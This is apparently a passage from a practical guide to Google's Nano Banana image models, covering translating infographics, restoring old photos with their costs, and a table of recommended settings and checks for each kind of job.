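Google's developer guide now has a translation example that first has 2.1 make an infographic about photosynthesis, then asks for a Spanish version with no other changes. That instruction is well worded, but the second request also sets a 16:9 aspect ratio and 2K resolution, which the first didn't. If the original had a different shape, the model would have to rearrange it, so both requests should use the same aspect ratio and resolution. The example also leaves the Spanish wording to the model, which is fine for a demonstration but not for a safety notice.

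Developers restoring an old photo can run the scan through both Nano Banana 2 and 2.1 and keep the version closest to the scan. Three 4K versions from each model would cost about 68 cents in total. Gemini app users have less choice because Google has moved the app to 2.1, but they can still generate several versions.

| Job | First choice | Settings | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | Nano Banana 2.1 | 1K for screens, 4K for print; medium thinking; no search | Spelling and numbers |
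| Dense page, wording supplied | Nano Banana 2.1 | 4K; high thinking; no search | Every word and digit against the approved text |
| Infographic, facts from the model | Nano Banana Pro | 2K or 4K; search on | Every fact against a reliable source |
| Translation | Nano Banana 2.1 | Same shape as the original; 2K or 4K; medium thinking; no search | Wording by a speaker of the language, then the rest of the picture against the original |
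| Old photo | Nano Banana 2 and 2.1 on the same scan | 4K; default thinking; no search | Faces, hands and lettering against the scan |
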